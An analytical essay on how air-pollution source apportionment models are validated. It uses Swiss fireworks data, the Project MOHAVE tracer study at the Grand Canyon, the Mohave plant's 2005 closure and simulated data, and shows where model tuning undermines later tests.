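The Houston studies relied on incident reports that the plants wrote themselves. Fireworks on a national holiday avoid this problem, because anybody can look up the date. Rai, Furger and colleagues (2020), in *Source apportionment of highly time-resolved elements during a firework episode*, measured the air beside the motorway between Zurich and Bern from 23 July to 13 August 2015, which included Swiss National Day on 1 August. They used the fireworks to choose and adjust their receptor model, so the same fireworks provide only limited evidence that the model is right.

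### Three weeks of hourly measurements

The monitor collected particles on a tape and measured their elements with X-rays every hour. It recorded 24 elements in PM10, and the team fitted PMF to 14 of them over 456 hours. The elements made up only about 20% of the PM10 mass, so the shares below apply only to that part of the mass.

| Factor | Main elements | Share of the measured elements |
|---|---|---|
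| Road dust and background dust (two factors) | Calcium in one, silicon and titanium in the other | 34% together |
| Secondary sulfate (formed in the air) | Sulfur | 21% |
| Wear from brakes and tyres | Iron, copper, chromium | 20% |
| Fireworks-II | Potassium | 11% |
| Fireworks-I | Potassium, sulfur, barium, chlorine | 7.4% |
| Sea salt | Chlorine | 3.7% |
| Industry | Zinc, lead | About 3% |

Fireworks have an unusual chemistry. Black powder is about 74% potassium nitrate and contains about 2.76 times as much potassium as sulfur. Barium compounds give green, copper compounds give blue, and bismuth makes some fireworks crackle. The displays are also short. At 23:00 on 1 August the measured elements reached 48.4 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 16 times their average.

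These features make some errors easy to see. A national holiday should not make sea salt surge at 11 pm, so a sea salt factor that surges then probably includes chlorine from the fireworks. But the calendar does not show how many fireworks people set off or where, and it can't separate fireworks from the bonfires that the Swiss light on the same nights, which also release potassium.

### One hundred starts and two kinds of solution

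When the team ran PMF without constraints, sea salt and fireworks stayed mixed at every number of factors from three to ten. Rai and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the firework signal and its changing composition. For high readings, the uncertainty that PMF uses to weight each residual was about 10% of the reading. If a factor gets an element wrong by half, the error adds about 25 to Q when the reading is 100 times the detection limit, but about 1 when it is twice the limit. PMF can therefore lower Q by using sea salt or sulfate to compensate for small errors in the fireworks factor, even if this makes the sea salt and sulfate factors less accurate.

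The number of random starts mattered too. Rai, Furger and colleagues report in *Response to Reviewer #3* that only one of their first ten starts gave the solution they preferred. For the published paper they ran 100 starts with nine factors, of which 24 gave that kind of solution and 76 gave a different kind. The fit was similar across all 100, with Q between 0.41 and 0.45 times its expected value, so Q was little help in choosing between the two kinds.

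The fireworks gave a reason to reject the most common solution. In the 76 solutions of that type, the sulfate factor spiked when firework smoke reached the monitor, which suggested that it included sulfur emitted directly by the fireworks. In the 24, it rose only slightly, as did the sulfate readings from a second instrument at the site. The factor's correlation with those readings (r²) was 0.91 in the 24 and at most 0.88 in the 76.

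This was a reasonable use of the event, and because of the second instrument, the choice did not rest on judgement alone. But even the preferred solution had a sea salt factor that rose strongly during the fireworks, so the team then constrained the model.

### How the team constrained the solution

The software lets an analyst supply a profile or a series of contributions and set a limit, called the a value, on how far the fit may move from it. With an a value of 0.1, a starting value of 50 can move to anything between about 45 and 55, and with 0.01, to anything between about 49.5 and 50.5.

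Rai and colleagues built up the constraints in stages:

1. They fitted the days without fireworks separately and took the sea salt profile from that solution.
2. They took the sulfate profile, and the sulfate contributions during the firework days, from the preferred nine-factor solution.
3. They estimated sea salt during the fireworks by drawing a straight line between the background chlorine readings on either side of each peak. This replaced 42% of the data points on the firework days.
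4. With these values nearly fixed, they fitted 11 firework hours to obtain a firework profile.
5. They fitted all 456 hours with a values of 0.1 for the three profiles and 0.01 for the sulfate and sea salt contributions during the firework period.

Rai and colleagues also tried to get a firework profile from the whole of 31 July to 4 August. Its ratio of potassium to sulfur was 2.55. The profile from the 11 hours matched black powder's ratio of about 2.76 and accounted for more of the main peak, so they kept it. They also chose the a value of 0.01 based on the result. They told the referee that they had picked it empirically because looser limits let firework peaks back into the sulfate and sea salt factors.

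The constraints made the fit to the 11 hours much worse, raising Q to about three times its value in an unconstrained fit with five factors. The EPA guide accepts a rise of only 5%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the unconstrained fit used several of its factors to describe the fireworks in more detail. An unconstrained fit with three factors had the same Q as the constrained fit with five. Rai and colleagues treat this as validation, but the 100 starts had just shown that an equal fit proves little.

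### Why the same fireworks could not test the result

In the final solution, Fireworks-I has 2.72 times as much potassium as sulfur, which Rai and colleagues describe as good agreement with black powder. But the team chose the starting profile partly because its ratio matched black powder, and then allowed each element to vary by only about 10%, so the final ratio was bound to be fairly close. The agreement would have been strong evidence if the model had arrived at the ratio freely.

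The sulfate factor has the same problem. The team chose the solution partly because this factor agreed with the second instrument during the fireworks, then held the factor's contributions almost fixed for those days. When the team presented the agreement as a result, the referee called it "obvious". The referee also rejected the draft's claim that the method could handle fireworks without disturbing the solution, because the constraints had completely changed the output. Rai and colleagues replaced it with the more modest claim that the method "provides a means for treating extreme events".

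The selection is still useful because it removed solutions with an apparent fault. But once an analyst has discarded every solution in which sulfate spikes during the fireworks, all the remaining solutions will pass a check for such spikes. Passing is therefore no evidence that a solution is right, since any that are wrong in other ways will pass too.

The fireworks also influenced which elements the team kept. The team kept bismuth, even though 93% of the bismuth readings were below the detection limit, because the readings during the firework peaks agreed well with separate filter samples. An anonymous referee, in *Interactive comment on “Source apportionment of highly time resolved trace elements”* (2019), called the cut-off rather arbitrary, since the team had dropped cadmium, another possible firework ingredient, even though only 87% of its readings were below the limit.

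To check whether 11 hours of data were enough, the team refitted the model to 1,000 resampled versions of the data. They kept only the 213 runs in which the firework factor had nearly the right ratio of potassium to sulfur and a peak of the expected size. The profiles in those runs were similar, but the team had selected the runs partly for that similarity.

Other researchers have tuned models to fireworks more openly. According to Rai and colleagues, Vecchi and colleagues doubled the weight of a firework marker and reduced the weights of other elements by trial and error until a fireworks factor appeared. The factor's appearance can't count as evidence for the model, because they would have kept adjusting the weights until they found one.

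### The second firework factor

Fireworks-II is harder to explain as a product of selection, because the team did not fix its profile. They added it because a single firework factor left large residuals during the celebrations. The referee found it strange that fixing one firework profile led to two firework factors, and asked whether the constraint had created the second. This is possible, because if the fixed profile cannot follow changes in the smoke's composition, a new factor will pick up the remaining smoke signal.

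The timing is inconclusive. Fireworks-I peaked at 23:00 on both 31 July and 1 August. Fireworks-II was highest at 04:00 on 2 August, five hours after the main display, and peaked again at 23:00 on 2 and 3 August. Rai and colleagues suggest leftover fireworks, bonfires or smoke from nearby cities as possible sources. A potassium-rich factor also appeared when they fitted only the days without fireworks, so at least some of this potassium may have come from something other than fireworks.

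The total attributed to fireworks depends on how the second factor is named. Fireworks supplied 18.4% of the measured elements over the three weeks if both factors are fireworks, but the figure could be as low as 7.4% if the second is mostly bonfire smoke. The referee who questioned the choice of elements suggested that data from the second instrument might have helped to separate the two.

### What would restore a test

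The most direct solution is to hold back an event. The team could choose the number of factors, the profiles and the constraints using the National Day, then apply the model to New Year's Eve at the same monitor. They would have to record their predictions beforehand and leave the sulfate and sea salt contributions unconstrained on the new night. If sulfate tracked the second instrument's measurements and sea salt stayed flat, the constraints would no longer explain the success. A mismatch in the firework profile would be less serious, because different displays use different mixtures.

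The larger display, on the evening of 1 August 2015, can't be treated as held back for testing, because the paper's dates are inconsistent. The paper dates the 11 hours from 21:00 on 31 July to 07:00 on 1 August, which would leave that display out of the fit. But it also reports the display's peak as a result of the same fit, and a fit gives contributions only for the hours it includes.

A factor that should not respond to the event can also provide a test, as long as the team has not fixed it. Road dust would be an easy test, because it is mostly calcium and these fireworks contributed almost none. The factor for brake and tyre wear would be a harder one. It accounts for 71% of the copper and 26% of the barium in the data, and fireworks contain both, so a faulty model could easily assign some of the smoke to it. The site also had hourly vehicle counts. If the factor jumped at 23:00 while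 traffic did not, the model would be mixing fireworks with brake and tyre wear.

The analyst has to be sure that the factor should stay flat. The sulfate factor should not stay flat, because fireworks release sulfur dioxide, some of which turns into sulfate before it reaches the monitor. Rai and colleagues found that sulfate peaked an hour after the main display, which fits this explanation, but they could not rule out some mixing with direct firework emissions.

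The team tested one part of their method on data they had held back. To see how well a straight line could fill in the missing sea salt readings, they created the same pattern of gaps in 38 randomly chosen stretches of ordinary data, where they knew the real values. The typical error was 42%. This is a large error, but the test could have gone badly and the team reported the result, so readers can learn more about the sea salt estimates from it than from the smooth curve in the final solution.

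### Removing the extreme days instead

In *Response to Reviewer #1*, Rai, Furger and colleagues say the main novelty of their work is that it includes a strong fireworks event, because analysts typically remove such events before fitting. Sheesley and Usenko (2024) followed that practice in *Source apportionment by Positive Matrix Factorization at Houston North Wayside*, a report for the Texas environmental regulator covering 128 daily samples of fine particles from July 2022 to June 2023. They removed 12 days as outliers and fitted eight factors to the other 116.

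Two of the removed days were 4 July 2022 and 1 January 2023, when potassium, magnesium and strontium peaked, probably because of fireworks. Sheesley and Usenko reasonably argue that PMF cannot model a source accurately from two days out of 128. The Swiss team had 65 hourly readings with firework smoke, which showed how the elements rose and fell together, but two daily averages show very little of this. If the two days had been left in the data, they could still have distorted the other factors, as the fireworks did in Switzerland.

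Removing the days is therefore sensible if the aim is to estimate routine pollution, but the way they were chosen is a problem. Sheesley and Usenko ran preliminary models that included many of the 12 days, found that the models could not reproduce the peaks in trace metals, and removed the days partly to improve the fit. They also left out chromium, lead, nickel and molybdenum, which the models predicted poorly. The final model's predictions of total particle mass then agreed closely with the measurements, but some of that agreement comes from removing days that the models fit poorly.

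One extreme day, 1 November 2022, was kept in the data because the model could reproduce it. According to the report's appendix, the zinc factor contributed 13.6 micrograms per cubic metre that day, about a sixth of its total over all 116 days. Keeping or excluding a single day can thus noticeably change a source's estimated share for the year. The Swiss team's referee cited a warning by Paatero and colleagues that wrong decisions about outliers can cause serious modelling errors.

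The removed days may also be the most informative, because a single source may dominate them, so a wrong profile for that source produces a larger error. In the Houston data, nickel and molybdenum peaked on many of the same days, which hints at a shared local source. Sheesley and Usenko recommend studying the peaks separately, using wind direction and the ratios between elements.

The removed days could also serve as a test. An analyst could keep the eight profiles from the 116 days fixed and estimate only the contributions on 4 July and 1 January, as in chemical mass balance. None of the eight factors represents fireworks, so a sound model should leave much of the potassium unexplained. However, one factor, which combines traffic with smoke from burning wood and other plant material, contains both potassium and most of the organic carbon. If its estimated contribution rose sharply to account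 for the potassium, and the model therefore predicted far more organic carbon than the laboratory had measured, the analyst would know that the model can attribute potassium from fireworks to wood smoke.

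## The Grand Canyon: a tracer released from one power plant, and its later closure

The Swiss team had seen the fireworks data before it settled on a model. In Project MOHAVE, a study of haze at the Grand Canyon, modellers first had to predict measurements they had not seen. The power plant the study focused on later closed permanently, so other researchers could also check how the air changed without it.

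The Mohave Power Project was a large coal-fired plant in Laughlin, Nevada, southwest of the canyon. It had no equipment for removing sulfur dioxide and emitted about 110 tons of the gas a day. Sulfur dioxide forms sulfate particles, which scatter light and cause haze. With funding from Congress, the EPA studied the plant jointly with its operator, Southern California Edison, and in partnership with the National Park Service. *Project MOHAVE Final Report* (Pitchford, Green and colleagues, 1999) presents the conclusions these partners agreed on.

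The Mohave plant stood almost exactly on a line from Los Angeles to the canyon, so the winds that carried its emissions to the canyon also brought pollution from southern California. Statistical methods that rely on changes in the weather have great difficulty separating two sources like these. One earlier analysis attributed anything from 0% to 20% of the sulfate at a canyon monitor to the plant, depending on the year. Pitchford and colleagues suspect that the plant's actual share varied less than this, and that the method divided the same southwesterly pollution differently between the two sources each time.

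### A gas from one chimney

The team marked the plant's emissions by adding a perfluorocarbon to the stack gas for about 30 days in the winter of 1992 and 50 days in the summer. Perfluorocarbons do not react with other substances or settle on the ground, and instruments can detect them at less than one part per quadrillion. The team kept the ratio of tracer to sulfur dioxide nearly constant. Critics had questioned the results of a 1987 study of the Navajo Generating Station, a coal plant near the other end of the canyon, because the tracer release had not kept pace with the plant's output.

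The team measured the tracer at about 30 sites in four states. The two most important were Meadview, 110 km from the plant near the western end of the national park, and Hopi Point, 280 km away on the south rim. In summer, the tracer rose above its background level on more than 90% of days at Meadview and about half of days at Hopi Point. In winter, it did so on about 6% of days at Meadview and never at Hopi Point.

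These measurements alone showed that the plant's emissions often reached the canyon in summer and rarely did in winter. They also gave the team a known answer for every 12-hour period, which it could use to test any method of estimating the plant's contribution.

### Predictions made before the tracer data

Several modelling groups predicted the tracer levels at one or both sites before they could see the measurements. Four of the models simulated how the wind carried and spread the plume. Two others were versions of chemical mass balance (CMB), the receptor model that takes source profiles as given. A CMB estimate of the plant's contribution can be converted to a tracer level because the ratio of tracer to sulfur in the stack was known.

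| Method | Site and averaging time | Predicted tracer ÷ measured tracer | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMB, National Park Service | Meadview, 12 hours | 3.98 | 0.03 |
| CMB, Brigham Young University | Meadview, 12 hours | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| HAZEPUFF (simulation) | Meadview, 12 hours | 2.07 | 0.02 |
| DRI/CSU particle model (simulation) | Meadview, 12 hours | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| DRI semi-Gaussian model (simulation) | Meadview, 24 hours | 0.81 | 0.00 |
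| HAZEPUFF (simulation) | Hopi Point, 12 hours | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| VISHWA (simulation) | Hopi Point, 12 hours | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| CMB, Brigham Young University | Hopi Point, 12 hours | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The third column compares averages over the whole study, so a value of 1 means that the model got the overall amount right, while r² depends on the timing. For example, the semi-Gaussian model came within 19% of the average at Meadview, but its predictions had no relation to the days when the tracer was high.

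The most striking results came from the two versions of CMB. One predicted about four times the measured tracer at Meadview and the other about an eighth, so their ratios to the measurements differ by a factor of about 30. A regulator relying on one version alone would have either greatly overestimated the plant's contribution or nearly cleared the plant.

The best r² was 0.17, for HAZEPUFF at Hopi Point, and even there the model predicted nearly three times too much tracer. Measurement error was about a third of the average reading at Hopi Point, which may explain some of the poor results there, but at Meadview it was about 6%, too small to explain the results.

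The plume was difficult to simulate because, over the 110 km to Meadview, an error of 5 degrees in the wind direction moves its centre by about 10 km. That can make a simulated plume miss the monitor completely when the real one passed directly over it. Wind errors cannot explain the errors of the CMB models, which work from the chemistry of the air at the monitor and do not need to predict where the plume went.

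The tracer also revealed a problem with a seventh method, RMAPS, which looks for patterns in how sulfate varies across a map. RMAPS had identified a "Colorado Valley Source" in the area of Mohave and Las Vegas. Researchers used the tracer to calculate the most sulfate that Mohave could have produced at each of 21 sites. At 13 of them, mostly south of the plant, RMAPS had attributed more than that to the Colorado Valley Source, sometimes more than twice as much. The researchers concluded that this source was not a valid representation of Mohave. The pattern itself may still have been right, since it could have included pollution from Las Vegas or further away.

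This was a much harder test than the Houston incident reports. The modellers had to predict both the timing and the amount for up to 99 separate periods, without knowing the answers. They only had to predict where an inert gas would go, and Pitchford and colleagues expected the models to do even worse with sulfate, which forms as the plume travels.

### The second round used the answers

After these failures, the team gave the modellers the tracer data, and every method behind the final estimates used them in some way:

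- Tracer mass balance regression (TMBR) fitted the measured sulfate directly to the measured tracer.
- TAGIT used the tracer to find sites that the plume had missed. It then subtracted the average sulfate at those sites from the sulfate at Meadview or Hopi Point and attributed the difference to Mohave.
- The HAZEPUFF modellers changed how their simulated plume spread, which reduced its overestimates. For 24-hour averages at Meadview, the new version predicted 0.84 times the measured tracer, with an r² of 0.24.
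- The Brigham Young group did not feed the tracer readings into its revised CMB model, but it used them to evaluate and modify the model. In some samples, the model could not account for all the sulfur oxides, and the group assumed that the remainder came from Mohave.

Pitchford and colleagues warn that the methods that used the tracer in their calculations "cannot be assumed to have the same predictive ability" without it, especially in different weather. HAZEPUFF's modellers, for example, tested their improved version on data that had guided their changes, as happened with the Swiss fireworks, so its r² of 0.24 may overstate how well it would predict the tracer in another summer. They could have checked this by adjusting the model to the first half of the summer and predicting the second.

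With another simulation, CALPUFF, the modellers used the known answers more subtly. Its predictions for the exact location of Meadview had an r² of 0.00. For each period, the modellers then compared the predictions for that location and the eight nearest grid points, and kept whichever was closest to the measurement. This raised the r² to 0.47 at Meadview, and from 0.08 to 0.80 at another site, Dolan Springs. Pitchford and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's treatment of transport was fundamentally sound and that small errors in the wind had merely shifted the plume.

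That may be true, but choosing the best of nine predictions makes almost any model look better. Suppose the measured level is 2 and a useless model produces random numbers between 0 and 4. On average, a single prediction will miss by 1 and the closest of nine by 0.2. Neighbouring points in a real model resemble one another, so the advantage would be smaller, though it would not vanish. The modellers could have measured this advantage by pairing each day's nine predictions with the tracer reading from a different day. If the r² stayed high, the agreement would have come from choosing the closest prediction rather than from the model.

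### Similar totals, different days

The revised methods produced fairly similar estimates of Mohave's sulfate contribution in a typical period. In summer at Meadview, their median estimates ranged from 1.7% to 3.3% of the measured sulfate, and their 90th percentiles ranged from 8.7% to 21%. For haze, measured by how strongly the air dims light, the medians ranged from 0.2% to 0.6% and the 90th percentiles from 1.3% to 2.8%.

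These ranges leave out two deliberately extreme runs of CALPUFF. In one, sulfate formed only in dry air. In the other, the plume spent three hours a day in cloud, where sulfate forms much faster. Including the second run raises the top of the 90th percentile range from 21% to 42% for sulfate, and from 2.8% to 5.0% for haze.

But the methods did not agree on which periods the plant had affected. Suppose one method estimates that the plant contributed 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of sulfate on four successive days, and another estimates 10, 3, 2 and 1. Both sets of estimates have a median of 2.5 and a maximum of 10, and charts of their sorted values would be identical. But the first method puts the plant's largest contribution on the last day and the second puts it on the first, so for each of those days at least one estimate is far off.

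The methods' actual disagreement was nearly as bad. Over 96 periods at Meadview, the revised CMB and HAZEPUFF estimates had a correlation of 0.03. TAGIT's correlations with the other methods ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. Two regression methods agreed reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.70, but both used the tracer readings as direct input, and one's estimates rose and fell exactly with the tracer. Their agreement could come from that shared input, just as the two receptor models in New Jersey could agree because they used the same 23 soil samples.

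The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the methods were right. Most of the methods could not give a negative contribution, so their low estimates all had to be close to zero. The tracer data limited the high estimates in several of them, and all of them studied the same plant. Methods that share this much can produce similar distributions even if they are wrong about most individual days.

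Pitchford and colleagues defend using percentiles because a decision about pollution controls depends more on how often the plant has a large effect than on the exact dates. This is reasonable, but it relies on the daily errors cancelling out. Some of the project's own analysts objected that the charts hid the disagreement, and the final report states that no method's result for any particular date deserves much confidence.

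The analysts could not resolve the disagreement between TAGIT's results and those of the other methods. If the plant contributed a lot of sulfate on a given day, it is hard to explain why sites outside the plume had just as much. But a mass of polluted air crossing the region can raise sulfate at some sites and not others, and TAGIT may wrongly attribute that difference to the plant. The other methods rely on an estimate of how quickly sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate, a rate that cannot be measured with the tracer.

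### What the tracer shares with the sulfur

The tracer left the stack with the sulfur dioxide, travelled on the same wind and mixed with the same air, so it is an excellent guide to where the plant's emissions went and how diluted they were. It did not turn into anything else or settle on the ground, and sulfur dioxide does both. The plant's share of the haze, F, depends on all of these steps:

$$F = T \times \left(\frac{S}{T}\right)_{\text{stack}} \times Y \times \frac{k}{b}$$

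Here T is the tracer measured at the site, S/T is the ratio of sulfur to tracer in the stack, Y is the fraction of the plant's sulfur that has become sulfate, k is the haze that each unit of sulfate causes, and b is the total haze. T and S/T together had an uncertainty of less than 15% at Meadview, but Y was far less certain. On a day with clouds, Y could be under 5% if the plume missed them, or 50% or more if it passed through them.

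Suppose the tracer shows that the plant's sulfur would make 1,000 nanograms of sulfate per cubic metre if all of it converted, and the monitor measures 2,000 nanograms in total. With that same tracer reading, the plant contributed 50 nanograms (2.5% of the total) if 5% of its sulfur converted, or 500 nanograms (25%) if 50% converted.

The speed of conversion explains this wide range. In CALPUFF's daytime calculations for dry air, about 2% of the sulfur dioxide converts to sulfate each hour, or about 6% in three hours. At the 20% an hour that the modellers assumed for clouds, about 49% would convert in three hours. Dry conditions seem to have been more typical, because the revised CMB model attributed about 40% of the sulfur dioxide at Meadview in summer to Mohave, but only about 5% of the sulfate.

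The tracer could still set a firm upper limit on the plant's contribution without a simulation. If all of the plant's sulfur had become sulfate and none had settled on the way, the plant would have caused at most about 23% of the haze at Meadview in any 12-hour period. The true maximum must have been lower. But in about half of the summer periods, this calculation gave more sulfate than the monitor had measured from all sources, so the tracer added no information beyond the sulfate measurement.

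The tracer was a better match for the ash particles that left the stack directly, because these do not have to form in the air. Tracer measurements imply a maximum of about 190 nanograms of these particles per cubic metre at Meadview. The team also looked for the tiny glassy spheres found in coal ash, and even if all of them came from Mohave, the total never exceeded about 30 nanograms per cubic metre. Pitchford and colleagues concluded that these particles alone would not cause noticeable haze. The sixfold gap shows that a tracer estimate can be wrong even for particles emitted directly, for example if some of them settled on the way.

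The researchers also compared the tracer directly with the haze and found almost no correlation at Meadview. This is good evidence that Mohave did not cause most of the haze, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. A thin plume that had passed through cloud could produce more sulfate than a dense plume in dry air, so any haze Mohave did cause might not follow the tracer closely.

Other substances tracked the haze much better. A statistical model used methylchloroform (an industrial solvent that mostly came from southern California), water vapour (which marked moist air from the south) and the Mohave tracer. Over 14 days, it accounted for 74% of the variation in haze, almost all of it through methylchloroform and water vapour. Pitchford and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link between haze and distant pollution could still involve local emissions, because polluted air from elsewhere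 may help Mohave's sulfur dioxide turn into sulfate faster.

The team stopped releasing the tracer at 7 am on 31 August, and the next two days had the highest sulfate levels recorded across the area that summer. Some analysts attributed a relatively large share of that sulfate to Mohave and others blamed different sources, but without the tracer, nobody could say how much of the plant's plume had reached the canyon.

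### Seven months without the plant

Unlike a tracer, a shutdown can test the plant's entire effect, because it also removes any sulfate that would have formed on the way. Mohave had already been out of service from June to December 1985. Murray and colleagues, as summarised by Pitchford and colleagues, compared sulfate at three sites during the outage with sulfate at the same sites in neighbouring years and found no difference they could attribute to the plant.

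This result is less decisive than it sounds because sulfate normally varied by 15% to 25% from year to year, which would have made a 5% drop hard to notice. The study's upper limits for the plant's average summer share at Meadview ranged from 11.6% to 21%. Switzer and colleagues later looked at shorter shutdowns between 1985 and 1987, when one or both of the plant's generating units were off. They too found no detectable change in sulfate at Meadview.

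Changes at other sources show why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Sulfur dioxide emissions in five southwestern states fell by about half between 1980 and 1991, largely because copper smelters in southern Arizona closed or installed controls, but sulfate at Hopi Point did not fall. Pitchford and colleagues suggest that air from the smelters seldom reached the canyon. An analyst who knew only that regional emissions had halved could have concluded that sulfur dioxide had little to do with sulfate.

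### The closure in 2005 and its control sites

The EPA acted before the modellers agreed. According to *Measurement of Haze and Visual Effects (MOHAVE)*, a page from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, the agency judged that Mohave was probably the largest single contributor to the canyon's haze because of how much sulfur dioxide the plant emitted, how close it was to the canyon, and evidence that it had some effect. In February 2002, the EPA issued a final rule requiring the plant to cut its emissions, based on a legal settlement the owners had already accepted. The owners estimated that new controls would cost more than $1 billion and instead closed the plant on 31 December 2005.

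National Parks Traveler's *Power Plant That's Been Obscuring Grand Canyon Views Shut Down* (2006) reported the closure as good news for visibility. The timing of the closure was useful to researchers because a legal deadline determined it, independently of that year's weather or haze.

Terhorst and Berkman (2010), in *Effect of coal-fired power generation on visibility in a nearby national park*, compared the three years before the closure with the three years after it. Terhorst was in the mathematics department at San Francisco State University, and Berkman worked at Berkeley Economic Consulting, a private consultancy. The paper names no client or funder.

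The closure study compared three monitors in or near the canyon with three control sites in Arizona, 100 to 300 km away. Project MOHAVE's tracer study helped the researchers choose control sites that the plume was unlikely to reach. If a regional change, such as cleaner cars or wetter weather, affects both groups equally, subtracting the change at the control sites from the change at the canyon leaves the effect of the closure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

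Average sulfate at Meadview fell by 0.11 micrograms per cubic metre after the closure, compared with an average fall of about 0.02 at the control sites, a difference of 0.09. In their full model, Terhorst and Berkman also adjusted for fires, cloud and unusual events at the monitors, and estimated separate effects for summer and winter. They kept only days when the wind at the plant blew towards the canyon, and excluded days with dust storm warnings.

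The closure lowered summer sulfate by an estimated 0.32 micrograms at Meadview, 0.26 at Indian Gardens (inside the canyon) and 0.19 at Hance Camp (on the south rim). All three reductions were statistically significant. Their order makes sense because Meadview is closest to the plant and the pollution was expected to travel up the canyon from there.

The 1992 tracer had hardly ever reached the canyon in winter, so a sound comparison should find almost no winter effect. At Meadview, the estimated change was close to zero. At Indian Gardens, however, sulfate rose by 0.11 micrograms relative to the control sites, which was also statistically significant. Terhorst and Berkman nevertheless write that they detected no winter change anywhere. Closing a coal plant should not raise sulfate, so something other than Mohave must have affected Indian Gardens and the control sites differently.

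This also changes the summer figures, because the equation measures the summer terms relative to the winter change. The full summer drop at Indian Gardens is therefore 0.26 − 0.11, or about 0.14 when calculated from unrounded values. The same correction gives about 0.12 at Hance Camp and leaves Meadview at 0.32.

Cleaner air from California may account for part of the result at Meadview. Sulfate in southern California fell by about 8% over the same years, which the closure cannot explain because California is upwind of the plant. Meadview is most likely to receive Californian air on the days that Terhorst and Berkman selected. If the control sites received less of it, the cleaner air would have lowered sulfate more at Meadview than at the controls, and the method would have wrongly attributed some of that difference to the closure.

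Terhorst and Berkman describe their summer estimates as a 3% to 10% drop in sulfate, which they say agrees with Project MOHAVE. Those percentages look too low, because they give Meadview's average summer sulfate as 1.63 micrograms, and the estimated drop of 0.32 is about 20% of that. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 33%. The lower end is close to the averages of 5% from the revised CMB model and 7% from TAGIT. The closure therefore supports the view that the plant contributed some sulfate in summer, but it cannot show which method estimated the amount correctly.

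### Did the haze improve?

Although sulfate fell, Terhorst and Berkman found no statistically significant improvement in visibility at any of the three sites. They measured haze in deciviews, a scale on which a change of one unit is small but noticeable, and concluded that there was virtually no evidence that the closure had improved visibility.

Part of the explanation is that coarse particles, which are mostly soil dust in this area, increased at all three sites after the closure and may have hidden the benefit of lower sulfate. The expected benefit was also small, since by the study's calculation, cutting sulfate by 0.20 micrograms would improve visibility at Meadview by only about 0.25 deciviews. The summer estimate for that site had a standard error of 0.49, so an improvement would have needed to be close to 1 deciview to be statistically significant. The study could not have detected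 the effect that its sulfate results implied, so finding no improvement is weak evidence that there was none.

The dispute that followed was mainly about how to interpret this result. In *Comment on "Effect of coal-fired power generation on visibility"* (2012), White, Farber and colleagues called the analysis "thoughtfully conceived and executed" but objected that Terhorst and Berkman had misleadingly presented it as discrediting the earlier studies. They thought it confirmed a consensus that regulators and the plant's owners had reached years before the closure. Several of the commenters, including Farber, Malm and Pitchford, had prepared the Project MOHAVE report, so they were also defending their own work.

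Terhorst and Berkman responded in *Reply to Comment on Effect of Coal-fired Power Generation* that they had not meant to discredit the whole project. They credited the tracer study with predicting what happened, which was a very modest improvement at best. They were criticizing the simulations of how pollution travels, which they said had failed to predict the outcome, and regulators' continued reliance on such models. They also denied that the results of the two approaches had ever agreed.

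White and colleagues have the better argument about the closure. Terhorst and Berkman wrote that the simulations had predicted an improvement of 5% or more, but 5% was the top of the range for the 90th percentile. It came from the extreme CALPUFF run, which had three hours of cloud every day. Even a 5% reduction in haze is about half a deciview, too small for the study to detect reliably. The closure data are therefore compatible with most of the simulations' 1999 predictions.

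Later CALPUFF studies made bolder predictions. One estimated that converting Mohave to natural gas would improve visibility by about 2 deciviews on the worst 2% of days. The closure could in principle test this, but 2% of a year is about seven days, and the monitors sampled only every third day. Three years of data would therefore include about seven such days, too few to confirm or reject the estimate.

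But Terhorst and Berkman are right to distrust the simulations. The best evidence is the 1992 blind test, in which none of the simulations could predict when the tracer would reach the canyon. There was a broad consensus among the researchers on the size of the plant's typical contributions, but not on the days when it made them.

### Cleaner emissions at the Navajo plant

The Navajo Generating Station provides a clearer result. It emitted nearly twice as much sulfur dioxide a year as Mohave. Between 1997 and 1999 its operators installed scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, on all three units, and emissions fell by about 90%. Green and colleagues, whose study Terhorst and Berkman describe, found that severe winter haze decreased and significantly fewer winter days exceeded a sulfate threshold.

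Winter sulfate at the canyon fell by about a third, while summer sulfate fell only slightly. In winter, the wind often carries the Navajo plant's emissions into the canyon, where fog and low cloud can turn sulfur dioxide into sulfate quickly. In summer, the wind usually comes from the other direction. A general improvement in the region's air would probably have lowered sulfate in both seasons, so comparing the seasons partly substitutes for a control site.

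If a 90% cut in emissions lowered winter sulfate by 33%, and nothing else changed, the plant had been the source of about 37% of it on average. The 1987 tracer study had attributed 70% to 80% of the sulfate at Hopi Point to the plant under certain winter conditions. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences accepted that the plant had contributed significantly at some times, but concluded that the study had not established how much. The drop in sulfate after the scrubbers were installed supports the committee's first conclusion, but it is an average over whole winters, so it cannot confirm the 70% to 80% figure, which applied to particular days.

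## Artificial data with known factors: pollution models and sparse autoencoders

The tracer at the Grand Canyon showed researchers only where one power plant's emissions went. With artificial data, they know the true contribution of every source to every sample. An experimenter invents the source profiles and daily contributions, calculates the readings they would produce, adds measurement error and gives the analysts only the readings. The experimenter can then compare the analysts' factors with the originals. Researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same way, with invented features in place of pollution sources.

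### Simulated air

Pollution researchers have used this design for decades. In the Quail Roost exercise of 1982, participants apportioned simulated data to sources, and Currie and colleagues published the results in 1984. In 2006, Brinkman and colleagues tested positive matrix factorization (PMF) on synthetic data about people's exposure to fine particles. In 2011, Habre and colleagues simulated sources with similar profiles to see how the similarity affected PMF. Belis, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has led exercises in Europe that compare the results of different receptor models.

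Comparing methods on real air cannot replace these tests, because nobody knows how much each source actually contributed. For example, in a table in the *European guide on air pollution source apportionment with receptor models* (Belis, Favez and colleagues, 2019), clay's estimated share of the PM10 is 16% with PMF, 31% with a simpler factor method and 41% with chemical mass balance (CMB). At most one of these figures can be right, and the comparison does not show which.

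A simulation can show where such errors come from. Suppose an experimenter simulates a day with 10 units from each of two sources, whose profiles over two substances are (4, 1) and (1, 4). The true reading is (50, 50), but measurement error raises the first value by 2% and lowers the second by 2%, giving (51, 49). With the correct profiles, CMB returns 10.3 and 9.7 units, so each estimate is off by about 3%.

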